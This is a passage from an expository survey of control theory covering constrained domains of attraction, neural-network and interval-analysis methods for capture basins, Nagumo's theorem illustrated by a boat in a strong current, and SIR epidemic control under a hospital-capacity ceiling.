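At each state, either J is falling along the evolution at the rate g, or J equals h. Grüne and Zidani prove that this equation, and the corresponding one for W, has a unique continuous solution that is zero at the attractor. The solution may have kinks, where it has no gradient, so they use a generalised notion of solution. The main gain is that W stays continuous, because a jump at the obstacle would make numerical approximation much harder. Earlier treatments often ensured continuity by assuming that a controller can always steer away from the edge, which is not possible in many practical systems.

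One choice of h that always works is the distance from the attractor divided by the distance to the nearest forbidden state. For the spring, that is r/(1 − |x|). The integral of the running cost up to time t is q(start) − q(state at t), where q is the earlier formula 1.5x² + xv + v². This gives

J = q(start) + the supremum of h − q along the evolution.

For a start at x = 0 with v₀ = 1, the limit raises W from 0.63 to about 0.83. With v₀ = 2, it raises W from 0.98 to exactly 1. With v₀ = 1.8, the weight succeeds, but it passes so close to the limit that J is about 61 and W is less than 10⁻²⁶ below 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds this W to 1. Any h with the right properties gives the same set in theory, but the choice matters a good deal in practice. In their computations, Grüne and Zidani use a function that rises to the obstacle with an adjustable slope.

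### Disturbances and controls

A *robust domain of attraction* contains the states from which the system converges under every disturbance. Camilli and colleagues obtain it by taking the largest total cost over all disturbances. For a controlled system, they take the smallest total cost over all controls, which gives the states from which at least one control makes the system converge. For convergence, the first set is the counterpart of the absorption basin and the second is the counterpart of the capture basin.

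Suppose the spring's friction coefficient can vary over time between 0.5 and 1.5. The worst case on the way out is constant low friction, which gives a peak of about 0.71 v₀, so every evolution from x = 0 stays within the limit only if v₀ is at most 1.41. The best case is constant high friction, which allows at least one evolution to succeed for v₀ up to about 2.27.

Grüne and Zidani also describe the robust domain through hitting times. Up to boundary points, it contains the states from which the system reaches a small ball around the attractor by a deadline and keeps a minimum distance from the obstacles, whatever the disturbance. The deadline and minimum distance may depend on the starting state but not on the disturbance. This description as an absorption basin with a deadline and a safety margin extends the coincidence theorem to systems with disturbances.

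The method assumes that disturbances vanish at the attractor. Uncertain friction meets this condition because no friction acts on a weight at rest, but wind does not, because a gust can still push the weight. Camilli and colleagues acknowledge that applications rarely satisfy the condition when the attractor is a single rest point, and they refer to extensions in which it is a larger set.

These cost functions are also linked to viability theory. In *A set valued characterization of ISDS Lyapunov functions*, Grüne and Saint–Pierre study systems whose inputs may keep pushing them away from rest. They show that the region above the graph of the smallest suitable Lyapunov function is an invariance kernel of an enlarged system, so algorithms for computing sets can also compute the function.

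### Solving the equation with neural networks

Grüne and Zidani solved their equation on grids, with about 30,000 points for a system with two state variables and about 200,000 for one with three. *Sum-of-squares* methods, which search for a polynomial that proves the result, avoid the grid but need polynomial dynamics. *Synthesizing Robust Domains of Attraction for State-Constrained Perturbed Polynomial Systems* (2018) uses a version of Zubov's equation for such systems. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 instead trains a neural network to approximate W. A *physics-informed* network is trained to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the equation at many sampled states. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to solve the equation for systems with disturbances.

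Meng and Liu handle obstacles with software made for systems without them by multiplying the velocity of the state by a factor that shrinks to zero at the obstacle. The system then follows the same paths but slows down near the edge and never crosses it. A path that used to hit the obstacle now stops there and no longer converges, so the ordinary basin of attraction of the slowed system is the constrained domain of the original one. The one-dimensional example above illustrates this. Multiplying x′ = −x, with the limit |x| < 1, by 1 − x² gives x′ = −x + x³, whose basin of attraction is the permitted interval. If we slow the spring in the same way, the trajectory that starts with v₀ = 2 slowly approaches x = 1 and never comes back.

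A trained network is only an approximation, so Meng and Liu check it with a program that proves inequalities over whole regions of states. Training took about 600 seconds for an oscillator with one or two obstacles. Checking took 700 seconds with one obstacle and 300 with two. The certified region is smaller than the true one, partly because W is so flat near the edge that small errors spoil its gradient.

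Networks trained without disturbances may have no certified region once the check includes disturbances. Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026), in *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, trained one set of networks with disturbances and another without, on three systems with limits. The networks trained without disturbances had the larger certified regions when the check also left disturbances out. When the check included the full range of disturbances, they had no certified region for two of the systems, a power grid with uncertain damping and a rod with an uncertain pivot. The networks trained with disturbances then had the largest certified regions on all three systems. Simple ellipses, the traditional estimate, also passed this check on all three, but covered less.

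The most informative comparison is *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (Malik, Tariq and Akhtar, 2026). Its robots follow a path under a controller whose formula breaks down in certain states. The permitted region excludes those states, such as zero speed for a wheeled robot or zero thrust for a drone. As long as the controller works, the errors in following the path obey linear equations, as the spring does. The total cost therefore splits as it did for the spring, into a known formula q and a second part that depends on how close the evolution comes to the limits, so the network has to learn only the second part.

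They simulated 50,000 starting states per system, treated the resulting region as the true one, and measured how much of it each method found. For methods that involve training, the figures are averages over four training runs.

| System | Malik and colleagues | Same network without the split | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot on a circle | 72.0% | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| Wheeled robot on a wave-shaped path | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.0% |
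| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 19.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The three other methods are the quadratic formula alone and two physics-informed networks, one of them Meng and Liu's. Malik and colleagues wrote their own versions of both networks, and they tuned their own method while watching its coverage on one of the four runs, so the comparison somewhat favours their method. But these advantages are too small to explain the gap. Even with a cut-off for W chosen using the simulated answers, neither physics-informed network covered more than 20.2%, 33.7% and 2.4% of the three regions respectively. The second column, which comes from the same network and much the same training, is the best evidence that the split itself causes the gap.

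The larger part of each estimate is supported by tests rather than proof. For each system, Malik and colleagues drew a million random starts and found one that lay inside the combined estimates but failed. The drone, which has six state variables, remains hard. Malik and colleagues also point out that their region is a viability kernel in viability theory, because a robot that stays where its controller works always converges to the path.

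### Escaping from an energy well

So far, each capture basin that matched a basin of attraction had a target around the attractor, but the target can also be the way out of the basin of attraction. Physicists describe a protein or a glass by an *energy landscape*, which assigns an energy to each configuration of its parts. Left to itself, the system loses energy until it settles in a local minimum, which is an attractor. To change shape, it has to gain enough energy to leave that minimum.

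Aubin and Lesne define a *well* of altitude y and duration T as a set of states from which at least one evolution reaches the rim, where the energy is exactly y, at time T without its energy exceeding y before then. They turn this into an ordinary capture basin by adding a clock that counts down from T. The permitted region contains the states with energy at most y, and the target contains the states on the rim with the clock at zero.

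If the weight on the spring moves in thick oil, its velocity is proportional to the force on it, and the spring gives a simple energy well. The energy is x²/2, and the weight slides towards the bottom of the well according to x′ = −x. Random knocks can add any velocity between −λ and λ. Aubin and Lesne propose bounded disturbances of this kind as an alternative to the random noise of standard models. The rim of the well is at x = ±1, where the energy is 0.5.

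If λ = 2, the quickest way out from the bottom is a constant push in one direction. Then x(t) = 2(1 − e^(−t)), which reaches the rim at x = 1 when t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For a duration of 0.5, the well contains only the states with |x| between about 0.35 and 1, because a weight that starts closer to the bottom does not have time to reach the rim. For any duration of 0.69 or more, the well contains every state up to the rim, since the weight can wait before it climbs. If λ is 1 or less, the downhill slide near the rim is at least as strong as any push, so the weight cannot reach the rim from below in finite time.

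The shortest time to the rim is the escape time, and Aubin and Lesne interpret its inverse as a chemical reaction rate constant. The escape time from the bottom is 0.69 for λ = 2 and 2.4 for λ = 1.1. In the standard picture of thermal noise, large knocks are rare but always possible, so the system eventually crosses any finite barrier. With bounded knocks there is instead a sharp threshold, here at λ = 1. Above it, the capture basin contains the states from which some sequence of knocks leads out, but it doesn't give the probability of such a sequence.

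Every state in this well lies in the basin of attraction of the bottom when there are no knocks, and also in the capture basin of the rim when λ = 2.

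## A boat slower than the current: the continuous-time theory

The weight in oil cannot climb to the rim when the downhill slide is stronger than the knocks. A boat slower than the current has a similar difficulty, but it can still reach some places because it can also move sideways. In 1931 Ernst Zermelo asked how a ship should steer through a known current to arrive as soon as possible. Work on his problem often assumes that the ship is faster than the current. For example, *A non-parametric Zermelo navigation equation for strictly convex control sets* (Della Rossa, Freddi and Pinatto, 2025) assumes weak currents to prove that a quickest route exists. In a weak current the boat can get anywhere, so the capture basin of any destination is the whole river. In a strong current, the boat may be unable to reach its destination at all.

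### The upstream cone

Suppose a current of speed 2 flows along a straight river 8 units wide. A boat can sail in any direction at any speed up to 1 relative to the water, and it has to reach a buoy in midstream without hitting a bank. Let x be the distance downstream of the buoy and y the distance to one side. The target C is the single point (0, 0). The permitted region K is the stretch with −10 ≤ x ≤ 10 and |y| ≤ 4, which ends at a weir. The boat's available velocities over the ground are

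F = {(2 + p, q) : p² + q² ≤ 1},

a disc of radius 1 centred on the velocity of the current.

The boat always moves downstream, at a speed between 1 and 3, so it cannot return to the buoy once it has passed it. From 6 units directly upstream, it reaches the buoy after 2 time units if it sails with the current at full power, and after 6 if it sails against the current at full power.

A line from the origin that just touches the disc is at 30 degrees to the downstream direction, because the sine of that angle is the boat's speed divided by the current's, or 1/2. The boat can therefore travel over the ground in any direction within 30 degrees of downstream, and in no other. A winding course doesn't help, because its average velocity also lies in the disc. So the buoy's capture basin is the part of the river inside a cone that opens upstream from the buoy with a half-angle of 30 degrees. At 6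 units upstream, the basin extends 3.46 units to either side of midstream, and from 6.93 units upstream it covers the full width of the river.

On the slanting edge of the cone, the current pushes the boat outward at a speed of 2 sin 30° = 1, measured at right angles to the edge. The boat can still reach the buoy only by cancelling this push, which takes full power pointed at right angles to the edge, into the cone. It then slides along the edge to the buoy at a speed of √3 ≈ 1.73. The spring's fastest successful start, v₀ ≈ 2.19, lies on the same kind of edge, because only full braking works from there.

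Inside the cone, the boat has more freedom. From 6 units directly upstream of the buoy, it can head straight for a bank at full power for 1.6 time units before it meets the cone's edge. From there, only one heading leads to the buoy, and the boat arrives 1.86 time units later.

### Contingent cones

For the river, we could work out all the boat's routes at once, which is impossible for most systems. But the edge of the cone suggests a test that needs only the velocities available at each state. If a set D is the capture basin, then at every state of D outside the target, some available velocity must point into D or along it. Otherwise the system has to leave D immediately.

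"Along" is clear for a straight edge, but a set can also have curves, corners and spikes. The *contingent cone* to D at x covers all these cases. A direction v belongs to it if, for some sequence of ever shorter steps from x in the direction v, the distance from the end of the step to D becomes negligible compared with the length of the step. In symbols,

T_D(x) = {v : lim inf (h → 0⁺) d(x + hv, D)/h = 0},

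where d(·, D) is the distance to D.

Suppose D is a round island of radius 1 and x is a point on its shore. A straight step along the tangent leaves the island at once, but a step of length 0.1 ends only about 0.005 from the shore, which is 5% of the step, and a step of length 0.01 ends about 0.00005 away, which is 0.5%. The ratio of distance to step length shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter, so the tangent direction is contingent. It should be, since a person can walk round the shore and always be moving along the tangent. For a direction that points 10 degrees out to sea, the ratio approaches sin 10° ≈ 0.17, so that direction is not contingent.

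At an interior point of the buoy's capture basin, every direction is contingent. At a point on the slanting edge, the contingent directions are those that point into the basin or along the edge. At the buoy itself, they are the directions back up the cone, and the boat cannot move in any of them. The test must therefore exempt the target, where the task is already complete.

Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced these cones independently in the early 1930s. Aubin quotes Severi as saying that he had the idea slightly earlier but did not blame Bouligand for not knowing of it, because Severi too preferred to think about a subject before reading about it.

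### Nagumo's theorem

A set is *locally viable* if, from each of its states, at least one evolution stays in the set for some time, however short. In 1942 Mitio Nagumo proved that contingent cones settle whether a set has this property. Let K be a closed set and let f be continuous. Then K is locally viable under x′ = f(x) if and only if

f(x) ∈ T_K(x) for every x in K.

According to Aubin, mathematicians forgot the theorem and rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years.

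One direction has a short proof. If an evolution starting at x stays in K, its position after a time h is in K and differs from x + hf(x) by an amount negligible compared with h. So f(x) is contingent to K at x.

For the converse, Aubin adapts Euler's method, which follows a differential equation in small straight steps. Each step may end slightly outside K, so he moves its endpoint to the nearest point of K before taking the next. Because the velocities are contingent, each correction is at most a small fraction ε of the step, and the corrections up to time T total at most εT. As the steps get shorter, ε goes to zero, and some sequence of these corrected paths converges to a true solution that stays in K.

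When the system has a choice of velocities, at least one of them must pass the test:

F(x) ∩ T_K(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in K.

This version needs some conditions on the velocity sets F(x), which the theorem about capture basins also uses.

### Identifying the capture basin from its edge

Aubin and Lesne state the following theorem. The capture basin Capt(K, C) is the largest closed set D that contains C, lies inside K and satisfies

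F(x) ∩ T_D(x) ≠ ∅ for every x in D \ C.

In other words, it is the largest closed set between C and K that is locally viable outside the target. The theorem has four assumptions:

- C and K are closed.
- The velocity set F(x) is convex at every state. It must also have a closed graph, which means that if velocities available at states approaching x converge, their limit is available at x.
- The velocities grow at most linearly, so that no speed at x exceeds c(‖x‖ + 1) for some constant c.
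- K \ C is a repeller, so no evolution can stay in it forever.

The river example satisfies all four conditions. F is the same closed disc everywhere, no speed exceeds 3, and a boat that misses the buoy goes over the weir within 20 time units.

Convexity ensures that the system can follow a limit of rapid switching. Suppose an autopilot always steers towards midstream at full power, and on the midstream line it can choose only full power to the left or full power to the right. Either choice would take the boat off the line, but the autopilot steers back towards the line as soon as the boat is off it, so no evolution can start there. If the autopilot can also choose any velocity in between, the boat can stay on the line.

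Linear growth rules out evolutions that reach infinity in finite time. It excludes x′ = x², for example, where the evolution from x = 1 is x(t) = 1/(1 − t) and goes to infinity as t approaches 1.

The main argument for the theorem starts with a set D that passes the test. From any state of D, take an evolution that stays in D for as long as possible. If it left D at a state outside C, local viability would allow it to stay a little longer, which is a contradiction. So it stays in D forever or until it reaches C. Since K \ C is a repeller, the evolution cannot stay there forever, so it reaches C. Every set that passes the test therefore lies inside the capture basin. The capture basin also passes the test, since a successful evolution stays in the basin until it reaches the target.

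The argument also shows that the boat will reach the buoy if it never leaves the basin, because the current prevents it from delaying forever. Staying in the basin wasn't enough to reach the target on the eight-state graph.

Under the same assumptions, the capture basin is also the only closed set D between C and K that is locally viable outside C and *backward invariant relative to K*. The second property means that any evolution in K that reaches D was already in D beforehand. If we follow a successful evolution backwards from the target, we therefore never leave D, so D contains the whole capture basin. *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* credits backward invariance to Hélène Frankowska's work on Hamilton–Jacobi equations and shows that it is equivalent to the condition D = Capt(K, D) in the two-sided fixed point.

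If the velocity sets also vary smoothly enough from state to state (the Lipschitz condition), contingent cones express the second property too. At each state of D in the interior of K, the reverse of every available velocity must be contingent to D.

We can test both conditions on cones of different widths. On an edge at angle α to the stream, the current pushes the boat outwards at speed 2 sin α, and the boat can push back at speed at most 1.

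| Half-angle of cone | Outward push of the current | Can a boat on the edge stay in the cone? | Can a boat outside enter across the edge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.68 | yes | yes |
| 30° | 1 | yes, with one heading | no |
| 40° | 1.29 | no | no |

The 20-degree cone is locally viable outside the target but too small, because the boat can enter it from outside. The boat cannot enter the 40-degree cone from outside, but it also cannot stay in that cone if it starts on the edge. Only the 30-degree cone is locally viable outside the target and closed to entry from outside.

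### A pool where the boat can wait

The theorem fails without the repeller assumption. Suppose a pier shelters a pool centred 7 units downstream of the buoy. The water is motionless within 1 unit of the pool's centre, and the current rises steadily to 2 over the next unit. A boat in the motionless water can switch off its engine and stay there forever. It can never reach the buoy, because it would have to cross 5 units of water that flows twice as fast as it can sail, so the pool leaves the capture basin unchanged.

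But the pool also passes the test, because a boat in still water can have zero velocity, and zero velocity is contingent to every set at each of its points. The largest closed set that passes therefore includes the cone, the pool, and every state from which the boat can reach the pool, such as the point 1 unit downstream of the buoy, where the boat has already missed its target. This set is Viab(K, C), and the extra states come from the Viab(K \ C) term in the union identity.

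The second description also fails to determine a unique set, because both the cone and this larger set are locally viable outside C and backward invariant relative to K. *Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* adds a third condition, that K \ D is a repeller. Only one set satisfies all three conditions, but it is Viab(K, C), not the cone.

A slower current causes more trouble for the first test. If the current's speed is 1 everywhere, the boat can hold its position anywhere by sailing straight against it. Every closed set between C and K then passes the test, so the largest such set is the whole river.

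The true capture basin in this current consists of the buoy and all the water upstream of it. It does not include the other points level with the buoy, because a boat there cannot move sideways without drifting downstream. The arrival time grows without bound as the starting position approaches any of those points. A boat 1 unit to the side of the buoy needs about 5 time units if it starts 0.1 units upstream, and about 50 if it starts 0.01 units upstream. The capture basin therefore isn't closed, so no theorem about closed sets can identify it.

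A deadline solves both problems. If we add a countdown clock to the state, as we did for the energy wells, every evolution leaves the enlarged permitted region in finite time, even if the boat waits in the pool. The repeller assumption therefore holds, and the theorem identifies Capt(K, C, T) for each deadline T. The capture basin is the union of these sets, so this identifies it too.

### An edge that works one way

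A boat can cross the cone's slanting edge outwards but not inwards, because no velocity available there points into the cone. If the engine of a boat on the edge cuts out for 0.1 time units, the current carries the boat 0.1 units beyond the edge. No later steering can reduce that distance, because the current always pushes the boat outwards at least as strongly as the boat can push back. The boat will therefore miss the buoy by at least 0.1 units.

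*Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* calls this the *barrier property* and proves it for Viab(K, C), provided that the velocity sets vary smoothly enough. It therefore also holds for the capture basin when K \ C is a repeller. Every evolution that starts on the edge of the set either stays on the edge or leaves the set, as long as it remains in the interior of K and away from the target. The chapter credits Marc Quincampoix with connecting barriers, already used in control theory and game theory, to the boundaries of viability kernels at the end of the 1980s.

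The restriction to the interior of K matters because part of the basin's boundary may be a limit of the permitted region. More than 6.93 units upstream, the cone's boundary is the river bank. A boat beside the bank can turn towards midstream and enter the cone's interior, which a boat on the slanting edge cannot do.

The barrier property makes it risky to operate at the edge of the basin, where the best controls leave no margin for error and the system cannot recover from a mistake without leaving K. Slightly overestimating the basin is also dangerous, because a controller might then steer the system to a state from which it can no longer succeed.

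### Proving which states belong

Ordinary numerical methods can make this kind of error. They replace the continuous system with a grid of points, and the computed basin may contain states from which the system cannot reach the target. Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin, in *Inner and Outer Approximation of Capture Basin Using Interval Analysis* (2007), avoid this by computing two sets, C⁻ and C⁺, such that

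C⁻ ⊂ Capt(K, C) ⊂ C⁺.

Every state in C⁻ certainly belongs to the basin, and every state outside C⁺ certainly does not. The states in between remain undecided.

The method works with rectangular boxes of states. Interval arithmetic applies each calculation to ranges of numbers and returns a range that contains every possible result. To follow all the evolutions from a box for a time t, the program guesses a larger box W that should contain them. It then adds to the starting box every displacement that the velocities in W could produce within that time. If the result fits inside W, a theorem of Picard guarantees that no evolution from the starting box leaves W before time t.

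C⁻ starts with the boxes entirely inside the target. The program adds another box if a single choice of control takes every state in it into C⁻ without leaving K. It removes a box from C⁺ if no control can take any state in it to the target or to the remaining part of C⁺. If neither test succeeds, the program cuts the box in two and tests the halves, until the boxes reach a minimum size. The target must have some area for this to work, because no box fits inside a single point such as the buoy.

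Their version of Zermelo's problem has an island of radius 1 in the middle of a river 16 units by 8. The boat's top speed is 0.8. The current's speed is about 1 far from the island, rises to 2 along the island's sides, and drops to zero at its upstream and downstream tips. The program divided the river into boxes from which the boat can certainly reach the island, boxes from which it certainly cannot, and undecided boxes between them.

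Their formula for the current also shows that the boat can hold its position on the centre line up to about 2.2 units upstream or downstream of the island's centre. K \ C is therefore not a repeller, and the tangency test could not have identified this basin. The interval method doesn't need K \ C to be a repeller, because it adds a box to C⁻ only after proving that the boat reaches the target from there.

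The proof that a box lies outside the basin is weaker in the 2007 paper. The exclusion test, as printed, checks only where the boat is at the end of the time step, so it could exclude a box from which the boat touches the island and then moves on. Delanoue, Jaulin and colleagues revise the test for the same problem in *Guaranteed Characterization of Capture Basins of Nonlinear State-Space Systems* (2008), but they also check only the end of the step. Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin fix this in *Capture Basin Approximation using Interval Analysis* (2011) by requiring the whole path to miss the target.

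The 2011 paper applies the corrected method to a car on a hilly road whose engine is too weak for the steep parts. The state is the car's position along the road, from 0 to 12, and its velocity, from −6 to 6. The engine can accelerate the car by up to 2 in either direction, gravity is 9.81, and friction is 0.7 times the velocity. The engine can hold the car at rest only on slopes of up to about 12 degrees, and parts of the road are steeper than 30 degrees, so the car may first have to back up the opposite slope to gain speed.

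The target is the set of states in a dip in the road, with position between 3.5 and 4.5 and velocity between −1 and 1. Lhommeau and colleagues map the states from which the car can certainly reach the target and those from which it certainly cannot, using smaller boxes where they need more accuracy. They do not report how much of K remains undecided. The car can also park forever outside the target, in a second dip near position 9.5. As with the pool, the tangency test would accept a car parked there whether or not it could reach the target.

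The computation needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because the program keeps cutting boxes in two. Both examples have only two state variables. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin later used interval analysis and capture basins to compute guaranteed inner and outer approximations of viability kernels. They also tested their method on the car on the hill, and their software handles two-dimensional problems.

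## An epidemic under a hospital ceiling: a purpose that can be completed

A simple model of an epidemic also has only two state variables, but here a formula gives the whole capture basin exactly. The *SIR model*, which Kermack and McKendrick introduced in 1927, divides a population into susceptible people, who can still catch the disease, infected people, and recovered people, who are immune. Let S and I be the susceptible and infected shares of the population, so that the recovered share is 1 − S − I. Without restrictions, the shares change according to

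S′ = −βSI and I′ = βSI − γI.

Here β measures how fast contacts spread the disease, and γ is the rate at which infected people recover. If people are infectious for seven days on average, γ is 1/7 per day. The *basic reproduction number*, R = β/γ, is the average number of people that one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. When only a share S is susceptible, that average falls to RS. Infections therefore grow while S is above 1/R, the *herd immunity threshold*, and fall once S is below it.

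A government can cut contacts by a fraction u, which replaces β with (1 − u)β. Its task is to end all restrictions for good without the infected share I ever exceeding H, the highest level hospitals can cope with. The permitted region K is therefore the set of states with I ≤ H.

Avram, Freddi and Goreac (2021), in *Optimal Control of a SIR Epidemic With ICU Constraints and Target Objectives*, describe a choice between two targets. One is eradication, where the government drives infections down to a very small number. The other is a "modus vivendi", a state from which the epidemic can run without restrictions and still stay under the ceiling. They choose the second, and the set of such states, which they call the no-effort zone, is the target C.

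### The peak formula

To find C, we need to know how high an unrestricted epidemic will rise. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(RS),

so I + S − (1/R) ln S stays constant as the epidemic proceeds. Infections peak when S = 1/R. Setting the constant's present value equal to its value at the peak gives

peak = I + S − (1/R)(1 + ln(RS)), for S above 1/R.

If S is already at or below 1/R, infections can only fall, so the peak is the present value of I. C therefore consists of the states with

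- I ≤ H, if S ≤ 1/R
- I ≤ H − S + (1/R)(1 + ln(RS)), if S > 1/R.

Suppose R = 2.5 and the ceiling is 10% infected. At the start of an outbreak, S is close to 1 and I is close to 0, so infections would peak at 1 − 0.4(1 + ln 2.5), or about 23%, more than twice what hospitals can cope with. For a state with few people infected to be in C, S must be at most about 0.75, which means about a quarter of the population must already be immune. The limit on S falls to 0.63 with 5% infected, and to 0.4, the herd immunity threshold, at the ceiling itself.

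### Holding infections at the ceiling

If the government does nothing at first, the outbreak meets the ceiling at S ≈ 0.82. To stop infections from rising further, each infected person must infect exactly one other, so (1 − u)RS = 1. The necessary cut in contacts is

u = 1 − 1/(RS),

which is about 51% at this point.

While infections stay at 10%, a seventh of the infected people recover each day and the same number of susceptible people become infected. S therefore falls by about 1.4 percentage points a day and takes about 29 days to reach 0.4. The restrictions can loosen as S falls. After 15 days, S is about 0.6 and a cut of 33% is enough. After 22 days, S is about 0.5 and the cut is 20%. At S = 0.4, no cut is needed and the state has reached the corner of C.

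### States that are already lost

A government may be unable to cut contacts by 51%. Let r be the reproduction number in a fully susceptible population under the strongest restriction available. If this restriction cuts contacts by 40%, then r = 1.5.

While S is above 1/r, infections rise under every available policy, but they rise least for a given fall in S under the strongest restriction. The best achievable peak therefore comes from the same formula with r in place of R. Once S is down to 1/r, the government can hold infections steady until the state reaches C. The capture basin of C thus consists of the states with

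- I ≤ H, if S ≤ 1/r
- I ≤ H − S + (1/r)(1 + ln(rS)), if S > 1/r.

For example, with S = 0.9 and 8% infected, hospitals still have room. But if the strongest restriction is 40%, infections will reach at least 11.3%, so this state is outside the basin. The table shows how the basin shrinks as the strongest restriction gets weaker.

| Strongest cut in contacts | r | Highest I in the basin at S = 0.9 | Immune share needed when few people are infected |
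|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 | 10% | none |
| 50% | 1.25 | 9.4% | none |
| 40% | 1.5 | 6.7% | none |
| 30% | 1.75 | 3.1% | 2% |
| 20% | 2.0 | no outbreak allowed | 11% |
| no restrictions | 2.5 | no outbreak allowed | 25% |

If the limit is below about 32%, the government cannot keep a new outbreak in a fully susceptible population under the ceiling, no matter how early it acts.

Avram and colleagues prove the formulas for both sets with tangency conditions like those for the boat. They describe the larger set, which they call the feasible zone, as the capture basin of the rectangle S ≤ 1/r, I ≤ H, together with the states in which nobody is infected. Freddi and Goreac (2023), in *Infinite horizon optimal control of a SIR epidemic under an ICU constraint*, give a more elementary proof, based on the fact that the paths for any one constant restriction never cross. (Managers of fisheries and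 other resources can sort states in a similar way, by what management can still achieve.)

Avram and colleagues also prove that on the curved edge of the basin, where S is above 1/r, only the strongest restriction keeps the state in the basin. The boat faced a similar constraint on the slanting edge of its cone. With a limit of 40%, an unrestricted outbreak reaches the curved edge when 7.4% are infected. If the government waits just over a day longer, until 9% are infected, the lowest peak it can achieve is 10.9%.

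### Arriving and postponing

Write P for the peak that would follow if the government lifted all restrictions now. While S is above 1/R, the peak formula and the two equations of the model give

P′ = −γuI.

Restrictions lower P, and without them it stays constant, so once P is at or below the ceiling, the state stays in C whatever the government does next. Avram and colleagues prove the same fact in terms of sets, showing that the states from which no restrictions are needed are exactly those from which the epidemic stays within the ceiling under every policy.

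The government has therefore achieved its purpose once the epidemic reaches C, and it can lift the restrictions. A capture basin doesn't guarantee this by itself, since a system may leave its target straight after reaching it, as the spring did after ringing the bell. The guarantee here comes from choosing as the target C, the viability kernel of the epidemic without restrictions, so the epidemic stays within the limit after the restrictions end.

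The government can also stay under the ceiling forever without reaching C. Suppose 1% of the population is infected, everyone else is susceptible, and the government permanently cuts contacts by 60%. Infections fall from the first day, so they never reach the ceiling, and S never drops below 0.86. But as long as anyone is infected, the state stays outside C, so lifting the restrictions would start a new wave. Similarly, the system on the eight-state graph could alternate between a and b without ever moving to t.

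A theorem of Freddi and Goreac rules out a compromise between these two outcomes. If the total restriction effort over all time is finite, S must fall below 1/R in finite time. Otherwise S would stay above 1/R, and only restrictions could bring infections down. A finite total effort could reduce them only by a finite factor, which contradicts the model, where infections always tend to zero. So with R = 2.5 and no vaccine, at least 60% of an initially susceptible population catches the disease under any policy that eventually ends restrictions.

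### The cheapest policy

Many policies lead from a state in the basin to C, and the basin does not rank them. Avram and colleagues measure the cost of a policy by adding up the reduction in transmission over time. Infections themselves cost nothing as long as they stay under the ceiling. For a long enough fixed period, with S below 1/R at the end, they prove that the following policy is cheapest:

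1. Impose no restrictions until the state reaches the ceiling or the curved edge of the basin.
2. If it reaches the curved edge first, impose the strongest restriction and follow the edge up to the ceiling.
3. Hold infections at the ceiling, loosening restrictions as S falls.
4. End all restrictions when S reaches 1/R.

If the state starts in C, the optimal policy is to do nothing. Their proof uses Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions that every optimal control must satisfy. They also show that the policy is essentially unique. Avram and colleagues note that the policy agrees with a 2020 result by Miclo, Spiro and Weibull from states with S at most 1/r, where step 2 never applies.

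When the government can hold infections at the ceiling without a full lockdown beforehand, the equation P′ = −γuI gives a shorter proof. In the example, P starts at about 0.233 and must fall to 0.1. A given restriction lowers P in proportion to I, so it does the most good when infections are as high as the ceiling allows. Since I is at most 0.1, the total effort must be at least

0.133/(0.1γ) ≈ 9.3 days,

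where one unit of effort is a day with no contacts at all. The 29 days of loosening restrictions add up to exactly this minimum. If the government held infections at 5% instead, it would need twice the effort to reach C.

With a limit of 40%, the government has to act earlier. It imposes the full 40% for about 14 days, while infections rise from 7.4% to 10%, and then holds infections at that ceiling for about 19 days. The total effort is about 9.8 days.

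The time needed depends heavily on the ceiling. For Italy in March 2020, Freddi and Goreac assume R = 3, a 14-day infectious period and a maximum cut of 63%. With 14 intensive-care places per 100,000 people and 4.5% of cases needing intensive care, their ceiling is only 0.31% of the population infected at once. Their formula then gives about seven years at the ceiling. The starting state is in the capture basin, but a purpose that takes that long to complete under restrictions is of little practical use. For autumn 2021, with the more contagious Delta variant, half the population susceptible and a ceiling of 2.1%, the same formula gives about 160 days.

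In the simulations of *Planning a Return to Normal after the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), restrictions end sooner when more hospital admissions are allowed, because immunity builds up faster. Vaccination has a larger effect. With 25,000 vaccinations a day and at most 8 admissions a day per 100,000 people, raising the share of people who accept vaccination from 50% to 60% shortens the wait from 777 days to 314.

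### Other costs and other controls

The cheapest policy spreads infections out more than it prevents them. In the example, another 22% of the population catch the disease after restrictions end, bringing the total to 82%, compared with 89% if the government never acts. In *Optimal immunity control by social distancing for the SIR epidemic model* (2020), Bliman, Duprez and colleagues instead look for the policy that minimises total infections when the government can intervene only during a fixed period. Strict containment then keeps S from falling far below the herd immunity threshold. *Minimizing the Epidemic Final Size while Containing the Infected Peak Prevalence* (2021) combines this aim with a limit on the peak.

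Freddi and Goreac penalize infections as well as restrictions. The optimal policy may include a second full lockdown after the period at the ceiling. In their simulation for autumn 2021, this second lockdown appears once the weight on infections is 20 times the weight on restrictions. Restrictions can be worthwhile even inside C, where the ceiling no longer requires them, but they still end after a finite time.

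Vaccination requires the opposite timing. *Optimality of vaccination for an SIR epidemic with an ICU constraint* (Della Rossa, Freddi and Goreac, 2024) studies a government that cannot restrict contacts but can vaccinate susceptible people at a limited rate. C stays the same, but the capture basin now contains states with every value of S, provided few enough people are infected. In the example, vaccinating 1% of susceptible people a day is enough even if nobody is immune at the start, as long as at most about 0.08% of the population is infected.

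They prove that the best policy is to vaccinate at the full rate from the first day and then stop. If the objective does not penalize infections themselves, vaccination stops when the state enters C. The likely reason for starting early is that, by the peak formula, vaccination at rate v lowers P at the rate v(S − 1/R), which is largest at the beginning because S only falls. Contact restrictions work best when I is largest, so it is better to delay them. *Pattern-preserving optimal control problems with increasing time horizon* (2025) obtains the same vaccination pattern from a general theorem about optimal policies over increasingly long periods.

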